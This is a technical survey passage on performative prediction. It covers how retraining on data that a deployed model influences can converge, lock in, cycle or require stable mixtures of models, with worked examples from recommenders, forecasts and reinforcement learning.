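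If the performative risk has several valleys, the theorem applies to each one separately and gives a region around its lowest point that retraining cannot leave. These regions lie inside the true basins but may not fill them, which is why the paper's title includes the word "approximate". If the three conditions hold for every model, there is only one valley, and every run ends there.

The second theorem puts no limit on the strength of the disturbance and assumes much less about the shape of the valley, but it restricts the direction of the wind. Dong and colleagues call the condition performative alignment:

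‖v‖² ≤ −u·v.

The alignment condition is equivalent to (u + v)·v ≤ 0, which means that the disturbance never points uphill on the performative risk. The second term in the rate of change is then zero or negative, so the risk falls at least as fast as it would under the slope alone. In one dimension, v must either be zero or have the opposite sign to u and be no larger in size. In the second case, the movement of the data undoes part of what a better fit gains, and an operator who ignores this movement reaches the bottom sooner than one who accounts for it.

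### A coin with two self-confirming forecasts

Dong and colleagues illustrate the theory with a single outcome that is either 1 or 0. The model is a forecast θ, the loss is half the squared error, and the outcome is 1 with probability φ(θ), where

φ(θ) = exp(1 − 1/(1 − (θ − 1)²))

for θ between 0 and 1. Below that range φ is 0, and above it φ is 1. As an illustration, let 1 mean that a new bank survives its first year, and suppose that depositors avoid banks with poor forecasts. A forecast of 0 then guarantees failure, and a forecast of 1 guarantees survival.

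As with the biased coin, a complete refit replaces θ with the true probability, here φ(θ), so the stable points are the solutions of φ(θ) = θ. Two of them are 0 and 1. The third solves

ln θ = 1 − 1/(θ(2 − θ)),

which gives θ ≈ 0.227. The curve is flat at the two ends, so both attract strongly. At 0.227 its slope is about 2.2, so each round slightly more than doubles a small distance from that point. This is also close to the steepest slope anywhere on the curve, and hence to the sensitivity of the distribution map. The convergence theorem would need a sensitivity below one.

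An operator who starts with a forecast of 0.20 will produce forecasts of 0.17, 0.11 and 0.02 in the next three rounds, and practically zero after that. One who starts at 0.25 will produce 0.28, 0.33, 0.45, 0.65, 0.87 and 0.98. Sampling error alone could account for the five-percentage-point difference between the two initial forecasts. Gradient steps lead to the same two end points, because they move θ up wherever φ(θ) is above θ and down wherever it is below.

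The loss is zero at both ends, because every bank fails when the operator predicts failure (0) and every bank survives when the operator predicts survival (1). The operator could not improve the forecast at either end, and no accuracy statistic would show that the other outcome was possible. Neither end is better by the operator's own measure, so by that measure this is path dependence and not lock-in. The depositors and the banks would probably disagree, since they are better off when the banks survive.

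Treutlein and Hudson, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, show that the same thing can happen beyond the coin example. They consider an "oracle", an AI system that only makes predictions, and score it by a rule under which reporting the true probability always earns the best expected score. A prediction is then stable exactly when it equals the probability that it brings about. Every stable prediction is therefore accurate, so requiring accuracy does not determine which one the oracle settles on. They write that this will depend on the initialization and on details of the procedure that finds the fixed point. They see some merit in this, because a system that does not choose its fixed point cannot choose one that serves its own goals. But this is reassuring only if the fixed point is unique and safe, or if most of the fixed points are safe.

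The coin also shows that retraining and descent on the performative risk have different basins of attraction here. The risk is PR(θ) = (θ² + φ(θ)(1 − 2θ))/2, which is zero at both ends and peaks at about 0.137 when θ is 0.40. An operator who knew the response φ and followed the risk downhill from 0.30 would end at 0. Retraining from 0.30 ends at 1, so the risk rises to the peak before falling to zero. Between 0.227 and 0.40, the disturbance is stronger than the slope of the risk, so retraining moves uphill.

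Dong and colleagues found numerically that the basin around 0 ends at about 0.23. Their first theorem guarantees convergence only for starts below about 0.06, roughly a quarter of the true basin, because a radius r that meets all three of its conditions can be no larger than about 0.062. They derive a guaranteed region that reaches to 0.21, but they do so by setting r to 0.40, where the performative risk peaks and its slope is zero. That forces c₃ to zero, and the limit on k then fails.

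Alignment does not explain the convergence either. Between 0 and 0.227, u and v are both positive, so the disturbance points uphill, as it also does near 1. Dong and colleagues reach a different conclusion in the appendix because an inequality changes direction when they apply the general condition to the coin. Retraining still converges at both ends because the disturbance there slows the descent without reversing it. Both theorems give sufficient conditions, so the coin has two attracting ends whether or not they apply, but they are less useful in practice for mapping basins.

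### Two equilibria in the recommender

In the two-item recommender, item A's reward is 0.5 + 0.3p and item B's simplifies to 0.9 − 0.3p, where p is A's share of the recommendations. The two rewards are equal when p is 2/3.

Without a penalty, a refit gives every recommendation to the item with the higher measured reward. If p is above 2/3, that item is A, and the next share is 1. A then earns 0.8 against 0.6 for B, so another refit changes nothing and "all A" is stable. If p is below 2/3, the operator moves everything to B, which then earns 0.9 against 0.5 for A, so "all B" is also stable. At exactly 2/3, each item earns 0.7 and the operator has no reason to change the share, but the smallest measurement error would move it to 0 or 1.

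If A starts with more than 2/3 of the recommendations, retraining therefore ends at an average reward of 0.8, when 0.9 was available. Unlike the coin example, this is lock-in in the full sense, because retraining can stay at an outcome that is worse by the operator's own measure. The operator doesn't have to begin with a strange model. A catalogue in which A appeared first, or a launch campaign that gave A 70% of the recommendations, would be enough. At that share, the measured rewards are 0.71 for A and 0.69 for B. The refit widens A's lead from 0.02 to 0.20, so the second batch of data seems to support the decision much more strongly than the first did.

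A small trial would not correct the mistake. If the operator at "all A" gave 5% of recommendations to B, the measured rewards would be about 0.785 for A and 0.615 for B. The trial would accurately measure what B earns when hardly anyone sees it. The operator would need different data to learn what B would earn if everyone saw it, which is the blind spot Miller and colleagues had in mind.

The average reward over all recommendations is 0.6p² − 0.7p + 0.9, which is lowest at p ≈ 0.58. An operator who knew the response and adjusted the share in small steps to raise this average would go to "all A" from any start above 0.58. Retraining by small steps goes to "all B" from any start below 0.67. For starts between these two values, the operator who ignores the feedback therefore reaches the better outcome, while the one who accounts for it gets stuck at the worse one. Accounting for the feedback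 helps reliably only if the operator compares distant options as well as nearby ones, as some algorithms that seek the performative optimum try to do.

The users in this example respond linearly, and the linear loops that Hardt studies have only one stable point, apart from a borderline case. The recommender differs because the operator makes an all-or-nothing decision. A platform whose users respond linearly can therefore have two equilibria if it always promotes the winner.

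### When recommendations change tastes

The coefficient 0.3 may reflect an effect of placement, if people click on whatever is at the top of the page, or a change of taste, if people come to like what they keep seeing. The operator could detect a placement effect by showing the two items in random positions to some users, whose clicks would then reflect what they prefer. If tastes have changed, users who have spent a year with A would choose it in random positions too, and would say in a survey that they prefer it.

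In the second case, the system is retrained on tastes that its predecessors created, so the data seem to confirm that its predecessors were right. This involves no statistical error, because users do prefer A. But the records don't show that the same people would have preferred B, and enjoyed it more, if the first model had been different. It is also harder to say in what sense B is the better outcome, because the rewards of 0.8 and 0.9 belong to people with different tastes, and someone devoted to A might not want to become someone devoted to B.

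Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2024), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, model this process in more detail. Their recommender represents a user's taste as a list of numbers, treats that list as fixed, and improves its estimate after every recommendation. It recommends items with a high predicted rating more often, and an exploitation level sets how strongly it favours them. Each recommendation also pulls the user's taste slightly towards the recommended item, by less and less over time. If tastes were fixed, the same algorithm would learn them correctly in the long run (Lankireddy and colleagues prove this when there are as many items as attributes), so any dependence on history comes from the changes in taste.

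At an equilibrium of this model, the estimate equals the user's actual taste, and the taste equals the average of the items that the system recommends. Consider the simplest case, two items at the opposite ends of a single scale, +1 and −1. An equilibrium taste x then satisfies

x = tanh(cx),

where c is the exploitation level and tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. If c is 0.5, the only solution is zero, so the user ends up in the middle and sees both items equally often. If c is 2, there are also solutions at about 0.96 and −0.96. These two attract and the middle one repels. At either of them, the user receives one item about 98% of the time.

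The recommender's estimate is exactly right in each of these equilibria. Checking it against the user's behaviour would reveal no error, even though the algorithm wrongly assumes that the user's taste is fixed. Lankireddy and colleagues conclude that algorithms which exploit more can polarize users' preferences, and connect this to the filter bubble, the tendency of a recommender to offer people an ever narrower range of content they already agree with.

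A model can also change who is present in the data. Dong and Ratliff simulate a company that uses a classifier to select job applicants in *Which Echo Chamber?*, an early version of their work with Zhang. Applicants belong to one of two groups, and productivity does not depend on group. If one of the groups makes up less than 30% of hires, fewer of its members apply in the next round, and if it makes up more than 30%, more of them apply, up to half of the pool. That group starts at 30% of applicants, and the company updates its classifier each round by a gradient step on 100 fresh examples.

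They ran the simulation from a classifier that favoured the group and from one that disfavoured it. After 300 rounds both classifiers had learned to ignore group membership, but the group was still well represented among the applicants in the first run and had dwindled in the second. The two companies ended with practically the same fair classifier and very different applicants, so an audit of the final model alone would not reveal the initial classifier's effect. Strictly speaking, this example goes beyond the basic theory, because the next pool of applicants depends on the last pool as well as on the classifier. Dong and Ratliff deal with this by counting the group's share as part of the model. They also found that participation hardly changed over 600 rounds when the response was weak, but that a strong response could drive the group away even from a favourable start.

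### Chosen curves and unmeasured ones

All of these results come from constructed examples. Nobody in this part of the literature measured how outcomes respond across the whole range of possible models and found that the curve crosses the diagonal more than once. Dong and colleagues say they chose φ because it equals 0 at one end and 1 at the other and is continuously differentiable. These properties are convenient for an illustration, but they build in the two extreme stable points.

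Moderate changes to the examples remove the second stable point. Suppose that only 40% of the banks depend on what depositors believe, and that each of the others survives with probability one half regardless of the forecast. The probability of survival becomes 0.3 + 0.4φ(θ). The slope of this curve never exceeds about 0.87, so retraining converges to a forecast of about 0.65 from every starting point, even though the forecast is still partly self-fulfilling.

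The direction of the feedback is also an assumption. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) cites evidence that people quickly get bored with very similar content, and notes that boredom produces negative feedback. If each item in the two-item recommender lost 0.3 of its reward at full exposure instead of gaining it, "all A" and "all B" would no longer be stable. Complete refits would alternate between them, while small steps would lead to a one-third share for A from any starting point. Real users may well acquire a taste for a genre while tiring of any single item in it. Anyone arguing for several equilibria has to say which effect dominates, and over what period.

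The researchers claim less than their examples might suggest. Dong and colleagues write that they expect the initial model to have a significant effect on the final outcome in many real situations. They acknowledge that their conditions on the response may be hard to check in practice, especially for someone who knows little about how the data shift. Dong and Ratliff call their hiring model a toy example. Kabra and Patel describe their regression problems as the tip of the iceberg and leave open how stable and optimal models relate in wider classes of problems.

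The examples show that retraining can have several resting points even with strong convexity, a smooth response and perfect accuracy, so a model's good behaviour does not prove that its history was irrelevant. How often such curves occur is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer because a platform has only one history and normally deploys models that differ little from the last one. Its records therefore cover only a short piece of the curve around the present model. Near an attracting stable point, that piece looks much the same whether or not the curve crosses the diagonal again further away.

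## The case for stable mixtures of models instead of one stable model

Retraining can settle only if at least one stable model exists, whether it always reaches the same model or reaches one of several depending on where it starts. If people respond abruptly or strongly to the model, a stable model may not exist or may be impractical to find. When Perdomo and colleagues introduced the framework, they acknowledged that they could guarantee neither a stable point nor convergence without assuming some regularity in how the data respond. In a third line of work, most of it from 2026, researchers therefore look for a stable mixture of several models instead of a single stable model.

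### A loop with no resting point

Perdomo and colleagues give a simple case in which no model is stable. The model is a forecast θ between 0 and 1, with squared error as the loss. The outcome is 0 if the forecast exceeds 1/2, and 1 otherwise. An example could be a school that gives extra help to students with a forecast of 1/2 or less, where the help alone decides whether a student graduates.

An operator who starts with a forecast of 0 sees only 1s and refits to 1. The next data contain only 0s, so the next forecast is 0, and the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 continues forever. Any other starting forecast leads to the same cycle, because the best fit is always 0 or 1 and each produces the opposite outcome. The performative optimum is a forecast of 1/2, with a loss of 1/4, but an operator who starts there refits to 1 at the next step.

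There is no stable point here because the response jumps at 1/2. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin's public schools that the likelihood of graduating jumps at the predicted probability below which students receive support. A jump doesn't always remove the stable point. If students graduated with probability 0.7 without help and 0.9 with it, a forecast of 0.7 would be stable, because students with that forecast get no help and graduate at that rate.

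### Stable points that exist but are hard to find

If the refitted model varies continuously with the deployed one, and the permitted models form a bounded set without holes or dents, then a stable point must exist, because Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends Simon's drawing argument to any number of parameters. With a single parameter, a stable point is also easy to find. The operator tests the model in the middle of the range. If retraining would raise the parameter, a stable point lies above the midpoint, and the operator can discard the lower half. Twenty such tests locate a stable point to within a millionth of the range. With many parameters, the operator can no longer tell from the direction in which retraining moves the tested model which half of the space contains a stable point.

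The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues requires ρ = εβ/γ to be below one. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once ρ is slightly above one, finding even an approximately stable point is PPAD-complete.

PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. The class is defined by a task on a network of arrows in which each node has at most one arrow coming in and one going out, so the network consists of separate lines and loops. Given one end of a line, the task is to find any other end in the network, which must exist because every line has two ends. A short program that computes the neighbours of any given node can describe a network of 2ⁿ nodes, so following the line to its end could take longer than the age of the universe. PPAD contains the problems that can be translated into this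 task, and a problem in the class is PPAD-complete if all the others can be translated into it. The best-known PPAD-complete problem is finding a Nash equilibrium of a game. Nobody knows a fast general algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem, and a fast algorithm for one would solve them all.

How far ρ must exceed one for the problem to be hard depends on the accuracy required. For an error tolerance τ, Anagnostides and colleagues construct hard cases in which ρ is at most 1 + τ/0.0147, so at a tolerance of 0.001, a ρ of about 1.07 is enough to make the problem hard. Efficient algorithms exist if ρ exceeds one by much less than the tolerance, so the transition is sharp.

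Finding a stable point can be hard even when the loss is squared error, the response is affine, and the only complication is that each parameter has to stay between 0 and 1. Without these limits, the stable point would be the solution of a system of linear equations, as it is on Hardt's video platform. But the limits mean that each parameter may end up at 0, at 1 or in between, and each combination leads to a different system. A model with 100 parameters has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ combinations.

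A second result doesn't depend on any conjecture about fast algorithms. If an operator can learn about the response only by choosing a model and observing what retraining would return, the number of trials needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of parameters, no matter how the operator chooses which models to try.

These hardness results describe worst cases, and a strong response does not by itself make a stable point hard to find. The coin with two self-confirming forecasts has a ρ of about 2.2, but it has only one parameter, and retraining finds a stable forecast within a few rounds. The results also do not establish how many stable points there are, so they are not evidence for path dependence. An operator could avoid the problem by adding a penalty strong enough to bring ρ below one, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may remove the meaningful equilibria,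 as the penalty in the two-item recommender did.

Gradual updating can also fail when there is only one stable point and that point is optimal. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study learners whose forecasts push the outcome in the opposite direction, as traffic forecasts do. If the learners take small enough steps, they converge to the stable point. But for any fixed step size, a large enough combined influence on the outcome can make the updates chaotic, meaning that there is an uncountable set of starting models from which any two runs repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate again. The starting model then keeps affecting later models indefinitely, even though there is only one stable point. This result also holds for a single learner.

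### Why low regret makes a mixture stable

A mixture μ is a probability distribution over models. Each time, the operator draws a model θ from μ, deploys it, and sees data from D(θ). The mixture is stable up to a tolerance τ if

E[ℓ(z; θ)] ≤ E[ℓ(z; θ′)] + τ

for every fixed competitor θ′, where both averages run over models θ drawn from μ and data z drawn from D(θ). The smallest τ for which this holds is the mixture's stability gap. The competitor faces the data that the mixture produced, and does not get to produce its own. A single stable model is the special case in which μ puts all its weight on one model.

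Farina and Perdomo show how to obtain such a mixture with tools from online learning, the study of algorithms that update after every new observation. The central quantity there is regret. After T rounds, in which the operator deployed θ₁, …, θ_T and observed z₁, …, z_T, it is

Regret = Σ ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(zₜ; θ),

the loss actually suffered minus the loss of the best fixed model in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm keeps this quantity growing more slowly than T, so the average regret per round tends to zero. It does so even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the next observation.

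They prove that the uniform mixture of θ₁, …, θ_T has an expected stability gap of at most Regret/T. The proof compares the mixture with an arbitrary competitor θ′, whose advantage is the average, over the T rounds, of the expected difference ℓ(z; θₜ) − ℓ(z; θ′) on data from D(θₜ). Because zₜ is a fresh draw from D(θₜ), each expected difference can be replaced with the difference observed on zₜ, and the resulting errors have mean zero. The average is then the total loss of the deployed models minus that of θ′, divided by T, which is at most Regret/T by the definition of regret.

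The proof makes no assumptions about how D(θ) depends on θ. It holds however strongly or abruptly people respond to the model, because their responses can't be worse for the learner than data chosen by an adversary. The same proof covers several operators who influence one another's data.

In the threshold example, the stability of the mixture depends on the algorithm. Retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1, and an equal mixture of the two is far from stable. Its loss is always 1, while a constant forecast of 1/2 would have had a loss of 1/4 on the same data. If the operator refits to all past data rather than the latest batch, a rule known as follow-the-leader, the forecasts are 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, approaching 1/2. The mixture of the first ten has a stability gap of 0.19, and the mixture of the first hundred has a gap of 0.025. The mixture also approaches the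 performative optimum here, but Farina and Perdomo note that this is not true in general.

Choosing uniformly among θ₁, …, θ_T means picking a random round of the run, so the theorem applies to the run as a whole, and the latest model need not be stable. The theorem also does not cover every way of updating. Standard online gradient descent has no regret because its steps shrink over time, whereas the chaotic runs of Piliouras and Yu use steps of fixed size.

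Farina and Perdomo's result is "unconditional" in that it puts no conditions on how the data respond to the deployed model. It still requires a no-regret algorithm for the loss, and the algorithms they use need the loss to be convex. Suppose the deployed model is a number between 0 and 1, every data point z equals it, and a model θ has the non-convex loss 1 − (z − θ)². The deployed model always has the maximum loss of 1, and other models do better the further they are from the data. For any mixture, either 0 or 1 has an average loss at least 1/4 lower than the mixture's. The stability gap therefore never falls below 1/4, as Farina and Perdomo prove in their later paper. There is also no general guarantee for neural networks, whose loss is not convex in their parameters.

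### Fewer deployments

The number of rounds needed can be a serious obstacle. If the gradient of a convex loss never exceeds 1 and no two permitted models are more than 1 apart, online gradient descent has an average regret of at most 1.5/√T. Reducing this bound to 0.01 takes 22,500 deployments, or more than 430 years at one a week. For a strongly convex loss with γ = 1, it takes about 340 deployments, or six and a half years.

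In September 2026, Farina and Perdomo published a method that needs far fewer deployments when the required accuracy is high. They argue that a large social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but be able to deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their method again discards half of the space at each step, which works because it now searches for competitors that could beat the mixture instead of for a stable point.

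The operator deploys a model and measures the slope of the loss on the resulting data. Because the loss is convex, only competitors on the downhill side can improve on the model on that data, so the operator discards the others and next deploys a model near the middle of the remaining region. After enough rounds this region is tiny, so no competitor beats every deployed model by more than a small margin. By the minimax theorem of game theory, the deployed models can then be weighted so that no competitor beats them by more than that margin on average. The operator can compute the weights from the recorded slopes without further deployments.

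In the threshold example, the operator would deploy 1/2, then 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on. The tenth forecast is about 0.501. An equal mixture of this forecast and 1/2 has a stability gap of about 0.0005, compared with 0.19 for the follow-the-leader mixture after the same number of deployments. No mixture in this example has a gap of exactly zero.

For a model with d parameters and a tolerance τ, the method takes about d log(1/τ) deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Farina and Perdomo prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case when τ is below 1/d. With ten parameters and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives 46 deployments. With 10,000 parameters it gives 46,000, more than the 22,500 for gradient descent, whose bound does not depend on d. The method therefore saves the most deployments when the model is small and the required accuracy is high. Large modern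 recommenders have many parameters and are not convex.

The same paper shows that if the conditions of Perdomo and colleagues hold with ρ at most one, the operator can average the parameters of all the models in the mixture to get a single model that is stable to the same tolerance. (The mixture must satisfy a slightly stronger condition, which the method can ensure.) If ρ is below one, the average is also close to the unique stable point, so starting from mixtures loses nothing. When the response is stronger, averaging can fail. For the coin with two self-confirming forecasts, an equal mixture of 0 and 1 is stable and has zero loss, but the average forecast of 0.5 leads to a probability of 0.72 and so is not stable.

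### Policies that act over several steps

A policy that makes a series of decisions poses a further problem because it influences which situations it will face. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of stability for mixtures of policies. A mixture is globally stable if no other policy would earn more, on average, in the environments that the mixture produces. This is the direct counterpart of the condition for predictions. Local stability also compares the mixture's actions with a competitor's, but weights each situation by how often the deployed policy encounters it rather than how often the competitor would. For a single policy, local stability means that no small change is expected to improve it.

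Mandal proves that local stability is always achievable. After each deployment, the operator raises the probability of the actions that led to higher rewards, with larger increases in situations that came up more often. After T deployments, the uniform mixture of the resulting policies has a local gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, however the environment responds.

Global stability can be impossible, even for mixtures. In Mandal's counterexample, a policy has to survive a chain of stages to earn any reward, and it chooses between two actions at each stage. Action 1 is the safe choice at every stage in one possible environment, and action 2 is in the other. Each policy produces the environment in which it is less likely to survive.

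When there are two stages and the wrong action is always fatal, a policy survives with probability at most 1/4, which it reaches by choosing at random at both stages. But in any mixture of policies, one of the two environments comes up at least half the time. A competitor that always plays the safe action for that environment would survive at least half the time, so every mixture has a global gap of at least 1/4 in survival probability. Checking local stability does not reveal this gap. If a random policy meets both environments equally often, switching to action 1 at just one stage raises survival to 1/2 in one environment and lowers it to zero in the other. The average stays at 1/4 and rises only if both stages change together.

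The counterexample depends on the transitions responding to the policy. If only the rewards respond, as in the two-item recommender, Mandal's second algorithm reaches global stability. If the transitions also respond but stay within a distance δ of some fixed reference, the algorithm reaches global stability up to a remainder of at most δγ/(1 − γ)³, where γ is the discount factor. This bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, it is 9, while no policy can earn more than 10 in total. Mandal also proves that some remainder is unavoidable, but only for learners with a limited amount of data, and for the same values of γ and δ that remainder is about 0.01.

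### Stable mixtures and lock-in

In the two-item recommender, "all A" and "all B" are each stable, so each is also a stable mixture. If the operator deploys "all A" with probability w and "all B" otherwise, and users respond to each draw separately, the average reward is 0.8w + 0.9(1 − w). On the same data, always recommending A would have earned 0.8w + 0.5(1 − w), and always recommending B would have earned 0.6w + 0.9(1 − w). Neither exceeds the mixture's average reward for any w, so every such mixture is stable. Allowing mixtures guarantees that a stable solution exists, but here it permits a continuum of them, with average rewards from 0.8 to 0.9.

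The starting point can still determine which of them is reached. Online gradient descent ends at "all A" if A's initial share is above 2/3 and at "all B" if it is below, and the average regret goes to zero in both cases. At "all A", regret is calculated using only what B earns when hardly anyone sees it, so a locked-in recommender still meets the no-regret guarantee.

Farina and Perdomo present their theorem as an explanation of why common algorithms "are naturally stabilizing and prevent runaway feedback loops". That claim is about endless updating, not the quality of the outcome. They acknowledge the finding by Miller and colleagues that a stable model can be the worst of all, and they leave open which conditions on the response would make stable solutions optimal too. The theorem does not specify which stable mixture a run will approach.

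They also extend the guarantee to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models, which would cover users whose tastes earlier recommendations have changed. But every competitor is then evaluated on users who already have those tastes.

The argument also assumes that users respond to each drawn model separately, which Mandal states explicitly for policies. This assumption fits users who see one drawn model for long enough to adapt to it, but not users who react to their overall exposure. If the operator alternates equally between "all A" and "all B" and users respond to the average, they behave as they would at an even split. The mixture then earns 0.70, while always recommending B would earn 0.75 on the same data, so the mixture is no longer stable.

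Where users do respond to each draw, a mixture gives the operator information that a single stable model cannot. Records sorted by the model that produced them would show a reward of 0.9 in the "all B" periods and 0.8 in the "all A" periods. The stability test pools these records, which hides the difference, but an operator who sorted them would see which extreme is better, provided the run included both.

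## How strong feedback must be for a second stable point to appear

Strong feedback alone does not give retraining a second isolated stable point. If the response is affine, retraining replaces a model θ with s + Bθ, where s is the stable signal and the matrix B carries the feedback. When two different models are stable under this map, every model on the straight line through them is also stable, because the map is affine. An affine loop can therefore have no stable points, exactly one, or a continuum of them.

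With a single parameter and feedback b, the only stable point is s/(1 − b) unless b is exactly one. When b is one, there is no stable point if s is nonzero, because each round adds s, but every model is stable if s is zero. Hardt's example of the latter is a language model trained only on its own output, which never changes if it has unlimited data. Path dependence is then complete, because the final model is the same as the first. But there is no lock-in, because retraining would never undo a disturbance.

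When b is above one, retraining moves away from the single stable point, as in the diverging example from Perdomo and colleagues. Runs that start on opposite sides of that point move in opposite directions, and stronger feedback only makes them diverge faster.

### Limits that bind

Most real models cannot diverge for long. A share of recommendations has to stay between 0 and 1, and a platform may cap its scores. Suppose that scores have to stay between −R and R and that retraining cuts off anything outside that range. The upper limit is stable if s + bR is at least R, and the lower limit is stable if s − bR is at most −R. Both attract nearby models when

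b > 1 + |s|/R.

With R = 10 and a stable signal of s = 1, a second stable point appears when the feedback b exceeds 1.1. At b = 1.5, the repelling point is at −2, so runs that start above it end at 10 and runs that start below it end at −10. If s is 6, b must exceed 1.6, so at b = 1.5 every run ends at 10. The feedback needed for a second stable point therefore increases with the stable signal.

On Hardt's video platform, the prediction for each video is updated separately. If 20 videos all satisfy the inequality, each prediction can end at either limit, so retraining has 2²⁰ attracting outcomes, just over a million. Anagnostides and colleagues also combine an affine response with a bounded range to construct cases where a stable point is hard to find.

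### The same loop in probabilities and in log-odds

The coin that Dong and colleagues analyse has an S-shaped response and two attracting forecasts. Hardt shows that an S-shaped response can still lead to an affine loop, which has at most one isolated stable point. These results seem to conflict because they describe the model on different scales.

Take a forecast p of the probability of a click, and suppose that deploying it makes the log-odds of a click b times the log-odds of the forecast. In log-odds, retraining simply multiplies by b. In probabilities, it replaces p with

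g(p) = pᵇ / (pᵇ + (1 − p)ᵇ).

For b = 2, this curve is flat at 0 and 1 and has a slope of 2 in the middle. Over three successive retrainings, a forecast of 0.60 moves to 0.69, 0.84 and 0.96, and a forecast of 0.40 moves to 0.31, 0.16 and 0.04. On the probability scale, retraining therefore has two attracting points, at 0 and 1. On the log-odds scale, the run from 0.60 is 0.41, 0.81, 1.62 and 3.24, which diverges. Hardt counts only finite scores, which gives one stable point, a repelling one at a probability of 0.5. Including probabilities of 0 and 1 gives three stable points in the same loop.

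The coin's curve is not exactly affine in log-odds, but its slope on that scale is above 1.5 at every forecast. The feedback is therefore also strong enough by Hardt's measure to make retraining without a penalty diverge. Both accounts give the same result for the coin, and an operator who caps forecasts at, for example, 1% and 99% would see lock-in at the caps on either scale.

For b = 0.5 the curve is steep at the ends and shallow in the middle. Its slope at 0 and 1 is infinite, so the sensitivity of the distribution map is also infinite and the convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues does not apply. Every run that doesn't start at exactly 0 or 1 still converges to 0.5. For example, a run that starts at 0.01 continues with 0.09, 0.24 and 0.36. A steep response separates runs when it lies between two possible outcomes, but here the steep parts are at the ends and push runs away from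 them and towards each other.

### Responses that level off

In many settings some people ignore the prediction. Suppose that a share m of them respond according to g with b = 2, and that for the rest the outcome is 1 with probability c, whatever the forecast. Retraining then replaces p with

(1 − m)c + m g(p).

If c is one half, the slope in the middle is 2m, and a second attracting point appears as soon as more than half of the people respond. The two attracting forecasts are

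1/2 ± (1/2)√(2m − 1).

The two stable points are close together at first, at 0.43 and 0.57 when m is 0.51. They move to 0.28 and 0.72 when m is 0.6, and to 0.11 and 0.89 when m is 0.8. Just above the threshold, the first model determines which forecast retraining reaches, but the two possible forecasts differ little.

This gradual separation depends on the exact symmetry of the example. If c is 0.6, the second attracting point appears only when about two thirds of the people respond, and it appears at 0.34, far from the existing one at 0.84. A small increase in responsiveness can therefore add a second, very different outcome to a loop that had only one. At m = 0.7, the attracting forecasts are 0.25 and 0.86, with a repelling one at 0.42.

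### Contraction, uniqueness and convergence

At m = 0.6 and c = 0.6 the steepest slope is 1.2, so the map is not a contraction. Runs that start at 0.45 and 0.55 first move apart, to 0.48 and 0.60. But the curve rises everywhere and crosses the diagonal only once, at about 0.81, so every run moves steadily towards that crossing and ends there.

Writers often treat contraction, uniqueness and convergence as interchangeable. Contraction guarantees the other two, and convergence to one point from every start implies uniqueness, since a run that began at a second stable point would stay there. The reverse implications fail, because the example just given converges from every start without being a contraction, and an affine loop with b above one has a unique stable point but diverges.

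Whether a map is a contraction also depends on how one measures distance. In *The Reflexivity Threshold*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) study several operators who retrain at the same time and affect one another's data. They build a matrix whose entries give the most that one operator's best response can move per unit change in another operator's model. If the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below one, the operators have a unique joint stable point and reach it from any start.

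Suppose that the second operator moves the first with strength 4, while the first moves the second with strength 0.1. A single round can quadruple the distance between two runs. But a disturbance takes two rounds to pass through both operators and return to where it began, and by then it has shrunk to at most 0.4 of its original size. The largest eigenvalue is the square root of 0.4, about 0.63. If we measure the first operator's changes in units 6.3 times as large as the second's, the distance shrinks to at most about 0.63 of its previous size in every round, so the apparent failure of contraction was an effect of the units.

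Mahrous and Di Pietro compare their condition with an older one that summarizes all the influences in a single number. For k operators in a ring, each affecting only the next with strength c, the older condition requires c to be below 1/√k, which is 0.25 for 16 operators, while theirs requires only that c be below one. They also construct systems just above their threshold in which every learner with only local information for a while accumulates excess loss in proportion to time. These systems are worst cases, and they do not show that a second stable point appears when the eigenvalue passes one.

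### What it takes to make policies converge

For policies, the main convergence theorem requires a penalty. Mandal and colleagues describe a policy by its visit counts d(s, a), the expected number of times that it takes action a in situation s, with later visits discounted. In each round the operator chooses the visit counts that maximize

Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) − (λ/2)‖d‖²

in the environment that the last policy produced, where r is the reward. Let ε_r and ε_p be the sensitivities of the rewards and the transitions to changes in d. Let S be the number of situations, and let H be 1/(1 − discount factor), roughly the number of future steps that matter. They prove that retraining converges to the same stable policy from every start if

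λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) H⁴.

Doubling the horizon multiplies the required penalty by 16. Doubling the number of situations multiplies it by about 2.8 if only rewards respond and by about 5.7 if only transitions do. The penalty is meant to make retraining reach a stable solution. Mandal and colleagues prove separately that such a solution exists without the penalty for any finite sensitivities.

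The theorem's condition is demanding even in a small example. With ten situations, four actions, a horizon of 10, fixed transitions and a reward sensitivity of only 0.01, λ has to exceed about 76,000. With λ that large, rewards between 0 and 1 change the visit counts, which add up to 10, by less than 0.0001 compared with setting every reward to zero. The policy would converge, but it would barely depend on the rewards.

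When the transitions are fixed, a much smaller λ is enough. The best visit counts are the point in a fixed convex set nearest to r/λ, and this point never moves further than r/λ does. Each round therefore multiplies the distance between two runs by at most ε_r/λ, so any λ above ε_r is enough, which here means above 0.01. Transitions that respond make the problem harder because they change which visit counts are possible. Mandal and colleagues therefore have to prove convergence on a set that moves from round to round, which they do by working with the dual of the operator's problem.

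Mandal and colleagues also bound how much reward is lost because of the penalty. Measured without the penalty, and for a suitable λ, the policy that retraining reaches falls short of the best policy in its own environment by at most order S^(3/2)(ε_r + Sε_p)H⁶. This shortfall goes to zero as the feedback does. In the ten-situation example, though, the expression comes to about 316,000 before constants, while no policy can earn more than 10. They expect more careful analysis to improve these bounds.

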